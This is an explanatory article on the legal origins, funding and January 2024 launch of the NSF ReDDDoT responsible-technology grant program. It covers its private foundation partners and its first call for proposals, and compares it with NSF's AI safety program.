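# The NSF ReDDDoT Program: Its Founding and Launch

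## The 2022 law behind NSF's technology directorate

Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) is a grant program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It funds research, education and implementation projects on the ethical and social aspects of new technologies, by teams that draw on several sectors of society. NSF launched the program with five private funders on 9 January 2024. NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) runs it. Congress set out TIP's duties, which include attending to ethics, in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, a law better known for its subsidies to semiconductor factories.

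Congress founded NSF in 1950 to support research and education in engineering and the nonmedical sciences. It is a major source of federal money for university research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), and had a budget of about $9.1 billion in fiscal year 2024. Each of its older research directorates covers a field, such as biology or computer science, while TIP works across fields. TIP supports "use-inspired" research, which starts from a practical need but still aims at new knowledge, and "translational" research, which moves results from the laboratory toward a product or public use.

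### A directorate before its law

NSF announced TIP on 16 March 2022, one day after President Biden signed an appropriations law that approved the new directorate (Ambrose 2022, *NSF Stands Up Directorate for Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships*). The House and Senate still disagreed about its mission and name. The Senate wanted it to work through a list of ten key technologies, with nearly $30 billion over five years, while the House wanted it to also take on broad societal challenges, with about $13 billion. Senator Todd Young, the lead Republican sponsor of the Senate's provisions, thought the House plan gave too little attention to emerging technologies and too little money to compete with China. In its statement, *The U.S. National Science Foundation is pleased to announce the establishment*, NSF called the step consistent with the appropriations law and said it looked forward to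 the legislation still to come.

That legislation, which Biden signed on 9 August 2022, settled the quarrel mostly by combining the two plans. TIP's purposes, now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, include advancing use-inspired and translational research, strengthening American competitiveness in key technologies, and expanding the domestic workforce in those technologies. Section 10387 requires the Director of NSF to keep two lists to guide the work, one of at most five national challenges and one of at most ten technologies. The American Institute of Physics's *CHIPS and Science Act Enshrines Policy for New NSF Technology Directorate* (2022) traced the technology list to the Senate and the list of challenges to the House.

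Congress supplied the initial entries, which stand in the U.S. Code. The challenges are national security, the productivity of factories and industry, a workforce short of needed skills, climate change and the environment, and unequal access to education, opportunity or other services. The technologies, in shortened form, are:

- artificial intelligence and autonomy
- high performance computing and semiconductors
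- quantum information science
- robotics and advanced manufacturing
- disaster prevention and mitigation
- advanced communications and immersive technology
- biotechnology and medical technology
- data management and cybersecurity
- advanced energy
- advanced materials

The Director must review the technologies every year and may add or delete areas as national needs change. The Director could therefore consider ethical questions each year when deciding what TIP promotes.

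### The money

Congress authorizes spending up to a set amount and provides the money through a separate appropriation. For TIP, the gap between the two has grown large. The authorizations below come from the U.S. Congress' *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act, Title III* (2022), the part of the CHIPS and Science Act that deals with NSF. The budgeted sums for 2023 and 2024 come from the chapters titled *Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP)* in NSF's 2025 and 2026 budget requests. The 2025 figure is from the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026).

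| Fiscal year | Authorized for TIP ($ million) | Budgeted for TIP ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,500 | 664, plus 210 in supplemental funds |
| 2024 | 3,350 | 618 |
| 2025 | 3,550 | 618 |
| 2026 | 3,800 | no separate figure; the administration requested 350 |
| 2027 | 4,100 | the administration requested 350 |

Over the first three years, TIP had about $2.1 billion to spend, a quarter of the $8.4 billion authorized. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Untold Story of the CHIPS and Science Act* attributes part of the 2024 drop in NSF's funding to the loss of more than $1 billion in supplemental money, which Congress had provided the year before but could not provide again.

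Publications often give a larger authorization of $20 billion, as does NSF's *About the "CHIPS and Science Act"* page, but the five yearly lines for TIP add up to $16.3 billion. The difference is probably the $4 billion that Congress authorized in NSF's education account for scholarships and fellowships in the key technologies. *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF's TIP Directorate to Make America More Competitive* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, compares the $20 billion with only $410 million received, but the $410 million counts only supplemental appropriations, so the comparison overstates the gap.

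In August 2024, TIP published an investment strategy for four of its ten technologies because it could not afford to start on all of them (Fortnam, 2024, *Citing limited budget, new NSF tech directorate prioritizes four areas*). Congress set aside no money for the ethics clause that applies to TIP, so any spending on it had to come from TIP's reduced budget.

### Section 10398, clause by clause

That clause is Section 10398 of the Act, a single sentence under the heading "Ethical, legal, and societal considerations" in the U.S. Code. It assigns the duty to the Director of NSF, not the Assistant Director who manages TIP, and uses "shall", the usual word for an obligation in a statute.

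The Director has two things to do. One is to engage "experts in the social dimensions of science and technology"; the other is to set up "formal avenues for public input". Congress defined neither. An expert might be a sociologist on a review panel or a lawyer on an advisory committee, and a formal avenue might be anything from a published request for comments to a standing panel of citizens. (A neighboring section does require an advisory committee for TIP, with knowledge of the social dimensions of technology among the kinds of expertise it should draw on.)

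Both measures are meant "to ensure that ethical, legal, and societal considerations are taken into account" in TIP's priorities and activities. Congress required that these considerations enter into the selection of the challenges and technologies under Section 10387, the award-making process, and "all stages of supported projects". On paper, the requirement applies from the decision whether to list a technology, such as immersive technology, through the last year of a grant for building it.

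The law applies the phrase "as appropriate" to consulting experts and to seeking public input, but not to the goal of including ethical considerations. A strict reader could therefore hold that the Director may choose which experts to consult and how to hear the public, and may even find that some decisions need neither, but may not leave out the ethical considerations. In practice the distinction is hard to enforce, because Congress set no deadline or measure of compliance, and a Director who did very little could still claim that no more was appropriate. TIP's annual report to Congress must describe the projects it supported, but the requirement does not mention ethics. Ethics is also missing from the list of required topics for the National Academies' evaluation of TIP after its first six years.

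Nor does the sentence call for a grant program, so whether ReDDDoT carries it out is a separate question.

Elsewhere in the Act, Congress used firmer language than in Section 10398, but for narrower purposes. Under Section 10394, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Research and development awards*, the NSF Director "shall consider, at a minimum," a set of factors that includes ethical, societal, safety and security implications when selecting recipients for TIP's research and development awards. For the Regional Innovation Engines, TIP's large regional coalitions, NSF must similarly consider how far applicants can work with partners to account for such implications. These provisions concern the choice of awards, while Section 10398 extends to the choice of technologies and the conduct of projects.

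### Section 10343 and its deadline

Section 10343, "Research ethics", covers all of NSF. It opens with a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion, that some emerging fields have ethical, social, safety and security implications that may be visible as early as basic research. The section also required the Director to revise NSF's proposal instructions within 24 months of the Act, by 9 August 2024, so that applicants would include ethical and societal considerations "where such considerations are applicable". The Director must evaluate what applicants write, with any relevant input from peer reviewers, and the considerations "shall factor into award decisions, as deemed necessary by the Director".

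Under the U.S. Code, applicants may describe readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society, or state that none are apparent. They may also explain how technical or social solutions could reduce the risks, and how partnerships could limit harm and increase the benefits. NSF must consult outsiders on what counts as a readily foreseeable risk. It must also fund research on the ethical implications of the work it supports and on ways to prevent harm.

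Section 10343 has a deadline and works through a document that every applicant reads. Section 10398 has no deadline and no such document, but it applies to decisions that applicants don't make.

NSF appears to have missed the deadline. It issued a request for information on how to carry out the section in August 2024, according to Seger (2024), in *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act*, or in September, according to UIDP (2024), a university-industry association. NSF asked, among other questions, how ethical, social, safety or security considerations could be included in the instructions for proposers and the review of proposals, according to Social Science Space's *NSF Seeks Input on Research Ethics* (2024). It had therefore probably not yet revised its instructions. FASEB, a federation of biological societies, was reporting on its answers in late November, more than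 three months after the deadline. Whether NSF made the revision later is unclear.

For research, NSF could build on ER2, its existing grant program for the study of research ethics. For a competition with a January 2024 target date, the agency rewrote the program's description to reflect priorities in the Act. NSF has since archived that call.

### Guston's case for a historic change

In May 2023, the magazine Issues in Science and Technology published the fullest public argument that these clauses mattered, *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations"* by David Guston, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University. The article is mainly about Section 10343 and treats Section 10398 as its companion. Guston called the change historic because, in his account, Congress had never before asked NSF to address ethical and societal questions across its entire portfolio, and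 NSF had never tried to.

The idea goes back at least to the debates among scientists and politicians over creating NSF after the Second World War. Most of the scientific elite wanted to keep the social sciences out because they feared these fields would taint physics and chemistry with ideology. The biophysicist Detlev Bronk disagreed, and recalled telling Congress that social scientists should work "hand-in-hand with natural scientists", so that some problems might never arise. Bronk lost, and NSF took about twenty years to bring the social sciences in formally. In fiscal year 2021, their directorate still accounted for only 4% of NSF's research spending.

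Guston's closest precedent within ordinary grant review is the broader impacts criterion. Since 1997 NSF has judged proposals on both intellectual merit and broader impacts, such as links to education, wider participation in science, and benefits to society. Congress redefined the criterion in 2010 amid general disappointment with it, adding aims like economic competitiveness and national defense. The philosopher Adam Briggle, whom Guston cites, objected that the criterion frames every impact as positive, although innovation produces both winners and losers. Briggle called this a "sleight of hand" in which policy threatens scientists with social accountability but then leaves science and its relationship to society unchanged.

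Guston took the criticism as a warning to NSF. Section 10343 improves on the older criterion in one respect, since it invites applicants to write about harm. But it also lets them assert that no harm is apparent, which a busy applicant may well find quicker. Guston also remarked that the Act does not invoke the broader impacts criterion. Section 10343 does not, but Section 10341 does, by ordering an independent assessment of how NSF applies the criterion.

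Guston's more hopeful precedents are the two centers for nanotechnology in society that NSF funded from 2005, one at Arizona State, which he directed until 2016, and one at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The Arizona center developed what it called anticipatory governance, which means building the capacity to think through a technology's plausible futures while researchers can still change its course. Ben Wender and colleagues, for instance, applied life cycle assessment, a method for adding up a product's environmental burden, to solar cells at an early stage of research. At Santa Barbara, Barbara Herr Harthorn and colleagues studied how experts and the public perceive risk. The Arizona center also brought members of the public together to discuss nanotechnology in human health and enhancement, which contributed to the development of "participatory technology assessment". Agencies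 including NASA and the Department of Energy have since supported such assessments. Guston wanted NSF to use them too, so that the "community" it consults would include lay people as well as the researchers it funds.

The centers are good evidence that NSF can fund serious work on the social side of a technology, but weaker evidence for a change across the agency. They were specialist groups with their own money, attached to one field, whereas under Section 10343, NSF puts a question to applicants in every field where it might apply. The precedent that did reach every applicant is broader impacts, which Guston cited as an example of what to avoid. He also made the law sound stronger than it is by quoting the words "shall factor into award decisions" without the phrase that follows, which leaves the matter to the Director's judgment.

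### The replies

*Issues in Science and Technology* published several responses under the title *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society*. All were favorable to the article, and the disagreements are mostly about who should do the work.

Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan, who had helped to pass the Act and was the ranking member of the House subcommittee on research and technology, placed its ethics provisions in an American tradition of scientific self-governance. She wrote that the law leaves researchers to use their "intellectual autonomy" on the ethical problems of their own work, and that they could turn to professional ethicists where they lack the tools. This is much milder than Guston's program, in which NSF itself studies and evaluates the societal side of everything it funds. Stevens was also more worried about money, and wrote that Congress still had to find the political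 will to fund the science part of the law.

Rayvon Fouché, a Northwestern University professor who had headed NSF's division of social and economic sciences, doubted that consultation would be enough. He wrote that social scientists often feel like sprinkles on a cupcake, added at the end and easily knocked off. He wanted them included from the start, and he wanted a substantive increase in support for social science, whereas Guston had put more emphasis on using what NSF had already funded. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) instead proposes to close the social sciences directorate and move the grants that fit the administration's priorities to other parts of the agency.

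Andreen Soley, who directed public interest technology at the think tank New America, saw the word "public" as the weak point. Public interest technology is the study and use of technical expertise for public benefit, and Guston, a founding member of its university network, had named the network as a resource for NSF. Soley replied that "ethical and societal considerations" mean little until someone specifies who must be included. In her view, the people most vulnerable to technological harm should come first, and established methods such as impact evaluations and user-centered design often fail to include them. Guston's "lay public" is a looser category. Section 10343 refers to "stakeholder input" and Section 10398 to "public input", but neither specifies whose.

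Angela Bednarek and Ben Miyamoto of the Pew Charitable Trusts raised what may be the most practical difficulty. They supported public engagement, which Guston presented as a set of robust methods ready for use, but asked for rigorous studies of when it improves research and for whom.

Evan Michelson, a program director at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, thought the most important word in Guston's article was "promised", in its first sentence. Guston had addressed NSF and Congress, but Michelson argued that the promise would also depend on private foundations, which have more freedom than a federal agency to try unusual ways of giving out money. One of his examples was participatory grantmaking, in which the people a program is meant to benefit help choose the awards. Michelson had an interest in the matter, since he worked for a foundation and his own program supported a project that involved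 Guston. NSF later acted much as he suggested on the need for private partners when it recruited five of them for ReDDDoT.

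## The launch announcement of January 2024

NSF announced ReDDDoT on Tuesday, 9 January 2024, and posted its call for proposals the same day. The date falls in the government's fiscal year 2024, which had begun the previous October. In its news release, NSF described a $16 million program to bring ethical, legal, community and societal considerations into the creation and use of technology. Five private funders joined it:

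- the Ford Foundation, a New York foundation that works mainly on inequality and has an endowment of $16 billion
- the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds work on AI and data for social purposes
- Pivotal Ventures, the organization through which Melinda French Gates invests and gives
- the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, one of several philanthropic bodies of Google's former chief executive and his wife
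- Siegel Family Endowment, whose chairman, David Siegel, co-founded the hedge fund Two Sigma

### Preparation in 2023

TIP's leaders gave no clear public sign of the program during 2023. In August, a year after the Act became law, Assistant Director Erwin Gianchandani and Deputy Assistant Director Gracie Narcho reviewed the directorate's work in NSF's *A message from TIP Leadership*. They counted more than 700 new awards and described programs in regional innovation, open-source software and job training, but none on responsible technology. NSF's *Annual Report of the U.S. National Science Foundation*, which covers TIP's work up to the same month, also does not include ReDDDoT in the plans for the coming year.

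The nearest thing to a hint of ReDDDoT came in a November newsletter, NSF's *TIP awards accelerate key technologies and benefit communities across the Nation*. In it, Gianchandani and Narcho promised "new funding opportunities for researchers and practitioners to work together" before the end of the year. That could describe ReDDDoT, but also most of TIP's other programs. Their preview of the year ahead, NSF's *Happy New Year from TIP!* (2024), covered regional engines, test beds, small-business funding and the investment roadmap, but did not mention ReDDDoT, which NSF launched in the second week of January.

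These omissions are weak evidence that nothing was under way, because TIP kept omitting the program after its launch. NSF's March 2024 budget request does not list ReDDDoT in its table of selected TIP programs. TIP's second annual report, which covers August 2023 to August 2024, also omits it (NSF, 2025). That report includes a $9.5 million call on polymers and a $1.2 million pilot, so size cannot explain ReDDDoT's absence from it, even though the program was small for a directorate with more than $600 million a year. NSF published the report in August 2025, under a new administration, so the choice of programs may reflect that year's priorities.

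The call for proposals is better evidence of preparation. By 9 January, six NSF directorates had signed on to NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024), eight NSF staff members were available to answer questions, and the five funders had committed money. Arrangements like these usually take months, so NSF and the foundations were almost certainly negotiating in 2023. It is unclear who approached whom.

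TIP had worked with such partners before. It had worked with the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures and the Walton Family Foundation on a $6 million prize competition for learning technologies, which NSF described in its first annual report on the directorate. It had also joined with Ericsson, IBM, Intel and Samsung for semiconductor research.

### The PIT-I Fund and the $4 million

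The foundations contributed through the Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund, or PIT-I Fund, a pool of money from several foundations. According to Siegel Family Endowment's *Public Interest Technology at SFE*, the fund tries to improve the technology field's capacity to respond to social needs. It spends on shifting mindsets, innovation, capacity building and resourcing. Its wider aim is to push government and business to put their own money into "technology for good". Siegel's list of contributors matches the five funders of ReDDDoT, except that it names Schmidt Futures, another of the Schmidts' organizations, where the NSF documents name the Fund for Strategic Innovation.

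The PIT-I Fund is a project of the New Venture Fund, a nonprofit that houses projects for donors, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog. By January 2023 it had supported the Federation of American Scientists, a Georgetown University fellowship for students who wanted to use technical knowledge in public policy, and a National Academy of Sciences committee on emerging technology. Much of this work was meant to bring technical advice or people into government. With ReDDDoT, the foundations also put money into a federal grant program.

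The only available figure for the foundations' contribution comes from one of them. Siegel Family Endowment wrote in *Siegel Announces Partnership with New National Science Foundation Program* that the PIT-I Fund had granted $4 million, which the program used "to secure $16 million of funding" from several NSF directorates. Read literally, this means that the directorates supplied $16 million and the foundations $4 million, for a total of $20 million.

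NSF's call, however, suggests that the $16 million included the foundations' $4 million. In it, NSF gave $16 million as the total funding, subject to the availability of funds, and wrote that the partners had committed to annual contributions for awards under the call. On this reading, NSF's own share would have been about $12 million, and the foundations would have paid a quarter of the total. This seems somewhat likelier, since the news release's headline attributes the $16 million to NSF and its partners together. But neither NSF nor Siegel stated whether the $16 million included the $4 million, and neither published a breakdown of the $4 million by foundation. The word "annual" also leaves it unclear whether the foundations meant their money to last beyond the first call.

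Siegel's word "secure" also implies that the directorates would not have spent this money on responsible technology without the grant. At the launch, NSF instead presented the foundations as partners who shared its commitment.

In April 2024, three months after the announcement, the Ford Foundation approved $2,103,000 to administer the PIT-I Fund until December 2025, including further joint grantmaking. The grant shows that the pool continued after the launch, but it came too late to be evidence of preparation in 2023.

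### Public interest technology

The fund grew out of a movement foundations had been building for several years. New America started a public interest technology program in 2017 with money from the Ford Foundation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and former US chief technology officer Todd Park, according to New America's *Executive Branch Announces $100M in New Funding for Public Interest Technology* (2024). In 2019 New America, Ford and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation launched the Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN), to which David Guston's university belongs. According to InfluenceWatch, Ford also used its reserves that year to set up a $50 million Catalyst Fund to invest with other funders in what it considered the field's basic infrastructure.

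The network had 48 colleges and universities when Siegel Family Endowment described it. Siegel complained that technology companies too often put speed and scale ahead of trust and equity. Its examples of the alternative include software that connects public health data to hospitals in real time, models that map the effects of climate change on a city, fellowships that place technologists in Congress, and work that criticizes technology's effect on civic life. The field is therefore partly a set of careers and partly a set of values, with boundaries loose enough that it could include both people who build technology and people who criticize it.

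In its call for proposals, NSF defined public interest technology in almost the same words as New America. NSF staff could have taken a definition already in circulation, so the similarity does not prove that the foundations drafted the passage. But the program took the idea from a field that its funders had paid to develop.

Six months after the launch, the White House held an event for the movement, where Darren Walker of Ford and David Siegel spoke. Agencies and foundations announced nearly $100 million in commitments there. New America named NSF among the contributors but did not specify whether the total included ReDDDoT's money.

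### The reasons given at the launch

NSF included statements from four people in its release. All four wanted technology to serve the public, but they gave different reasons for the program.

Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's Director, said that because technologies have broad effects on society, it is essential to "engage and enable diverse communities" as discoveries move into practice. NSF would do this through "co-design", which generally means that the people who will use or live with a technology help to shape it. It would seek community input, build in community values and draw on a wide range of academic and professional voices. Panchanathan described a process but named no particular harm for the program to prevent, and he did not address what a project should do when a community disagrees within itself or with the researchers.

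Walker, Ford's president, began with the threat that "unaccountable technology poses to social justice" and said the program would respond by developing the expertise of public interest technologists with roots in their communities. Walker also wanted innovation, equity and ethics to count equally in technological progress. Congress asked for less in Section 10398, which requires ethical considerations to be "taken into account" but not to carry equal weight. Walker called the program a "covenant between philanthropy and government", which suggests a lasting obligation on both sides, but the funders' commitment in the call covers only contributions for awards made under that call.

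Vilas Dhar, president of the McGovern Foundation, stayed closest to the wording of the law. Dhar said that community values and "ethical, legal, and societal considerations", the heading of Section 10398, should shape technology, and that this belief also drove the foundation's work. For Dhar, the test was whether AI, biotechnology and climate technologies advance equity, sustainability and justice. These three fields roughly match the call's priority areas for 2024, except that NSF's third area was the prevention or mitigation of disasters, which included climate change.

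Katy Knight, who headed Siegel Family Endowment, worried that technology was advancing faster and faster, "from generative AI to quantum computing", often without enough discussion of its "negative impacts or unrealized potential". Unlike the others, Knight raised the problem of unrealized potential, which implies that failing to build a useful application is a failure, as is building a harmful one. Knight hoped the program would bring in "new and often forgotten perspectives" on technology's part in civic life.

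The four reasons overlap, but they would lead to different judgments of the same project. Suppose a team carefully consults residents about an AI system for allocating disaster aid, and the residents approve a design that sends most of the money to homeowners. The project would do well on community participation but could still fail Walker's and Dhar's standard of equity. A technical team might find and fix that flaw without consulting anyone, which would satisfy Dhar's interest in results more than Panchanathan's interest in co-design. None of the four offered an example of a technology that went wrong, or evidence that the program's approach would have prevented it.

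Neither the four statements nor the rest of the release mentions American competitiveness, the constant theme of TIP's own messages. In August, Gianchandani and Narcho had called TIP's mission critical to advancing that competitiveness. Although TIP runs the program, NSF quoted neither of them at the launch, nor any other TIP official. It also quoted nobody from Pivotal Ventures or the Schmidt fund, so the announcement does not include those two funders' reasons. The Ford Foundation's version, *NSF and philanthropic partners announce $16 million in funding*, quotes only Panchanathan and Walker.

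### Reception

The trade press reported the launch briefly and almost entirely from the release. FedScoop's *NSF announces $16M program for responsible tech design with philanthropic partners* repeated the aims and Panchanathan's statement, with no comment from outside the partnership. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, added the award sizes but wrongly assigned all 28 to 36 expected awards to the program's first phase, when NSF had given that figure for both phases together. Two days after the launch, Gill (2024) neutrally summarized the announcement for computing researchers in *The National Science Foundation and philanthropic partners announce the new ReDDDoT program*, on the Computing Community Consortium's blog.

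The warmest response came from the university network, PIT-UN. In *Exciting New Federal Funding Opportunity for PIT*, it welcomed the emphasis on work across disciplines and sectors, urged its members to apply, and pointed them to its guides to federal grants. It also called it "particularly heartening" that NSF had included public interest technology in the program's priority areas. This was an overstatement, because the priority areas were AI, biotechnology and disasters. In the passage PIT-UN quoted, NSF listed public interest technology as one kind of work it would consider, alongside projects based on industry practices or standards. PIT-UN was not a disinterested judge either, since Ford, Siegel and Schmidt Futures all helped to fund the network and its grants.

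The funders also tried to reach organizations beyond the usual applicants. Siegel Family Endowment wrote that the program aimed to open NSF's process to first-time applicants, and that the endowment was encouraging its own partners in public interest technology to apply. *New funding opportunity in responsible tech from NSF and philanthropy* (Pettit, 2024), an outreach email forwarded by a member of a nonprofit data network, included sample social media posts and newsletter items for readers to adapt. Such publicity can tell a small community group about a grant, but the group must still complete a long federal application with many rules. For an earlier program aimed at institutions with little NSF experience, TIP had gone further by arranging training for 50 organizations as they wrote their proposals.

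### Private funders and a federal program

The coverage of the launch contains no criticism of the foundations' part in it. That is a little surprising, because one could easily object that a private donor that pays a minority share of a federal program may gain a say over how the government spends the rest. Some of the donors' wealth also came from Google and Microsoft, companies with a direct interest in what counts as responsible AI.

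The closest criticism on record comes from InfluenceWatch and predates ReDDDoT, since its sources date from January 2023 or earlier. InfluenceWatch objected that the PIT-I Fund had no website and, as a project of a larger nonprofit, did not have to disclose its finances separately. It also described the Ford Foundation and Pivotal Ventures as left-of-center and the fund's grantees in similar terms. The objection about disclosure has some merit, since the size of the foundations' contribution to a public program is known only from one sentence on one donor's website. The political label is less informative because it does not show that the fund influenced any particular decision.

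NSF did not answer critics directly, but its call for proposals limits the donors' role. The donors take no part in merit review, in which outside experts help NSF judge proposals, and do not intend to sit in on the review panels. NSF may show them information about proposals being considered for funding, along with anonymized reviews. An NSF program officer weighs the reviews and recommends which proposals to fund, and senior NSF staff make the decision. In return for the donors' money, grantees acknowledge them in reports and publications.

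These rules are a good answer to the fear that a foundation might pick the winners, but they do less to address concerns about who shaped the program, because they apply only after proposals arrive. The call already contained the goals, the priority areas and the definition of public interest technology, and NSF did not explain what part the foundations had played in choosing them.

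## The first call for proposals and its fit with the law

The call for proposals that NSF posted on launch day, numbered NSF 24-524, is the fullest account of what ReDDDoT was for. In it, NSF invited teams from several disciplines and sectors to study responsible ways of designing, building and releasing technologies, and to show them working in practice. It set five goals:

- fill gaps in research, innovation and capacity on responsible technology
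- bring together broad communities that can improve how people design and use technologies
- train the science and engineering workforce in responsible approaches
- speed up social and economic benefits while finding ways to avoid or reduce harms
- enable communities, including poor and marginalized ones, to take part in every stage of a technology's development, from the first ideas onward

NSF set no targets for these goals, and speeding up benefits can conflict with avoiding harms. A longer trial of a medical AI system, for example, delays its benefits as well as its harms. NSF gave no guidance on how much delay a team should accept.

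For 2024, every proposal except those for workshops had to address at least one of three priority areas: artificial intelligence, biotechnology, or the prevention or mitigation of natural and human-caused disasters. The disaster category included climate change mitigation and environmental sustainability. All three areas come from the Act's list of ten technologies, and a project could also address others.

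NSF did not explain why it picked these areas, but the choice may reflect which directorates took part. These were TIP and the directorates for biology, computing, geosciences, STEM education, and the social, behavioral and economic sciences. Work on manufacturing, new materials or quantum technology would fit most naturally in the directorates for engineering and for mathematics and physical sciences, which did not join. For its online office hours, NSF assigned AI to a program officer from computing, biotechnology to one from biology, and disasters to one from TIP.

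### Four kinds of grant

NSF divided the money into two phases. Phase 1 covered planning grants, workshops and "translational research coordination networks", which bring together people who work on putting research to use. Phase 2 covered full projects. The totals below assume that every Phase 1 grant is for the maximum amount.

| Kind of grant | Expected number | Size of each | Length | Total ($ million) |
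|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning grant | 10–12 | up to $300,000 | up to 2 years | 3.0–3.6 |
| Coordination network | 2 | up to $500,000 | 3–4 years | 1.0 |
| Workshop | 8–10 | up to $75,000 | up to 1 year | 0.6–0.75 |
| Phase 2 project | 8–12 | $750,000–$1,500,000 | 3 years | 6.0–18.0 |
| All grants | 28–36 | | | 10.6–23.35 |

The planned $16 million was well short of what NSF would have needed to make the maximum number of awards at the maximum sizes. After Phase 1, NSF would have had about $11 million left for Phase 2, enough for eight projects of about $1.4 million each or twelve of about $0.9 million each.

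The planning grants were for teams that still had to find partners, identify research questions or run pilot studies. NSF expected each team to be ready to apply for a Phase 2 project under a later call by the end of its grant, but gave no date or budget for that call. A team could spend two years preparing for a call that might never be issued.

The coordination networks had to start new communities. NSF would not pay to keep existing ones running, so the university network PIT-UN could not have used such a grant for its operating costs. Workshops had the widest scope, since they could address any of the ten technologies or five national challenges in the Act. NSF wrote that workshop results could help inform ReDDDoT's priorities.

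Phase 2 was for teams with experience in responsible technology and a record in one of the priority areas. They had to submit a one-to-three-page plan for how the partners would work together and sustain the collaboration. NSF set the minimum at $750,000 because it thought work across disciplines and sectors required at least that much effort.

### Applicants and reviewers

Colleges and universities could apply, as could American companies, nonprofits (including community organizations) and federally recognized tribes. Within state, local and tribal governments, only units dedicated to innovation, economic development or workforce development could apply. A city's housing department or police force, which might use an AI system on residents, could join a project as a partner but could not submit the proposal. NSF set no limit on the number of proposals from one person or institution.

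Phase 1 proposals were due on 8 April 2024, 90 days after the call appeared, and Phase 2 proposals were due two weeks later. This left little time to recruit a community group that had never worked with a university, so the schedule probably favored teams whose members already knew each other.

Reviewers applied NSF's two standard criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and three more that NSF wrote for ReDDDoT. For those three, they judged whether the project addressed a need in responsible technology, whether it would share its results across disciplines and sectors, and whether the team's expertise and its plans to include stakeholders suited its goals.

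The three extra criteria do not cover how likely a project is to reduce harm. They also replace the goal of empowering communities with a milder question about plans to "integrate relevant stakeholders". A reviewer could approve a plan to consult residents four times a year without asking whether the residents could change or stop anything. NSF encouraged "authentic engagement" with the people most affected by a technology, but it left applicants to decide what that meant for their own projects.

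### What the call offered for AI

NSF's examples of work it might fund apply to all its priority areas, so none is specific to AI, but their relevance to AI is clear.

Under methods and tools, NSF suggested studying "guardrails" in the development process, such as codes of conduct, ethical guidelines and technology audits. In an AI project, an audit might compare how often a hiring system wrongly rejects applicants from different groups. NSF also wanted people to work together to define principles like fairness, transparency and safety, and turn them into something developers can apply. This is hard because a hiring system can satisfy one reasonable definition of fairness and violate another.

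NSF's research examples were about who makes the decisions. They included how communities can create "ongoing, effective governance mechanisms" that adapt as a technology changes, and which models of co-design work with partners from several sectors. For instance, a city might give a panel of residents the authority to review each new version of an AI system that handles public service requests. NSF's suggestions for education included internships, clinics, new degree programs and courses in which students work for outside clients.

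Most of these projects would study or change the people and institutions around an AI system. NSF included safety and security among the values a project might consider, but did not ask for technical proof that a system is safe.

### The technical alternative

Near the end of the program description, NSF listed other funding that might suit some applicants better. One option was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, through which the computing directorate funded technical research on AI safety. The call for that program, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), provided for $10 million a year in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. The planned total of $20 million was for AI safety alone, whereas ReDDDoT's $16 million covered AI and two other areas.

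Applicants to the safety program had to state in plain English what safety would mean for their whole system and under what conditions it would hold. They also had to provide a way to determine how far the system met that standard, and to check it through simulation, prototypes and work with real systems. NSF wanted "rigorous evidence", either analysis backed by experiments or mathematical proof. It was concerned about failures such as a system reporting unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions or competently pursuing an objective nobody intended. It also invited research on interpreting the internal logic of trained models, but excluded work on defending systems against attackers.

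NSF put $10.9 million into the first awards. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal management, they went to 11 projects, including some on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

If a hospital wanted an AI system to recommend which patients need intensive care, teams in the two programs might do different work on it. A team in the safety program might set a maximum rate of missed emergencies and show that the system stays below it even when patients differ from those in its training data. A ReDDDoT team might ask patients, nurses and doctors how many unnecessary admissions they would accept to avoid one missed emergency, and who should investigate the errors. The safety team needs someone to choose the acceptable rate, and patients need a way to know that the system meets it, but NSF did not require applicants to either program to do both kinds of work.

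Private money also supported the safety program. Open Philanthropy, a funder with a program on risks from advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it. If the planned $20 million included that grant, the grant made up a quarter of the total, probably the same share that the foundations paid of ReDDDoT. NSF was stricter about conflicts of interest in the safety program. It barred employees of Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. The ReDDDoT call has no such rule for its five funders.

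NSF's advice to consider the safety program came very late. That program's last deadline was 16 January 2024, one week after NSF posted the ReDDDoT call, and the safety call scheduled no further rounds. By the time ReDDDoT proposals were due in April, applicants could no longer submit technical projects to the safety program.

### "Aligned with" the law

After listing the five goals, NSF wrote that "in this way" ReDDDoT was "aligned with" Section 10398 of the CHIPS and Science Act, which covers ethical considerations in TIP's work. This is a weaker claim than saying that the program fulfills the duty in that section.

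Erwin Gianchandani, the head of TIP, later went further in NSF's release announcing the program's first awards. The announcement came on 23 September 2024, according to Jamison (2024) in *NSF Invests in Ethical Development of Emerging Technologies*. Gianchandani said that the program aimed to ensure that TIP advances new technologies responsibly, and that Congress had called on TIP to invest in "exactly this approach" when pursuing the key technologies.

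If Gianchandani meant Section 10398, this was an overstatement, since Congress did not tell TIP there to invest in anything.

A better basis for the statement is Section 10383, on TIP's activities. According to the U.S. Code's *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation* (2023), the Director must pursue TIP's purposes by making several kinds of awards, as far as appropriated money allows. One kind involves partnerships with other NSF directorates, including to study questions that could affect the design, safety, security, operation or deployment of the key technologies, "or the social and ethical consequences". This is close to ReDDDoT's full name and its structure of six directorates. "Exactly" is still too strong, because the word "or" means TIP could satisfy the passage with a program on, say, the design of user interfaces. But Gianchandani was right that Congress wanted TIP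 to spend money on this sort of research.

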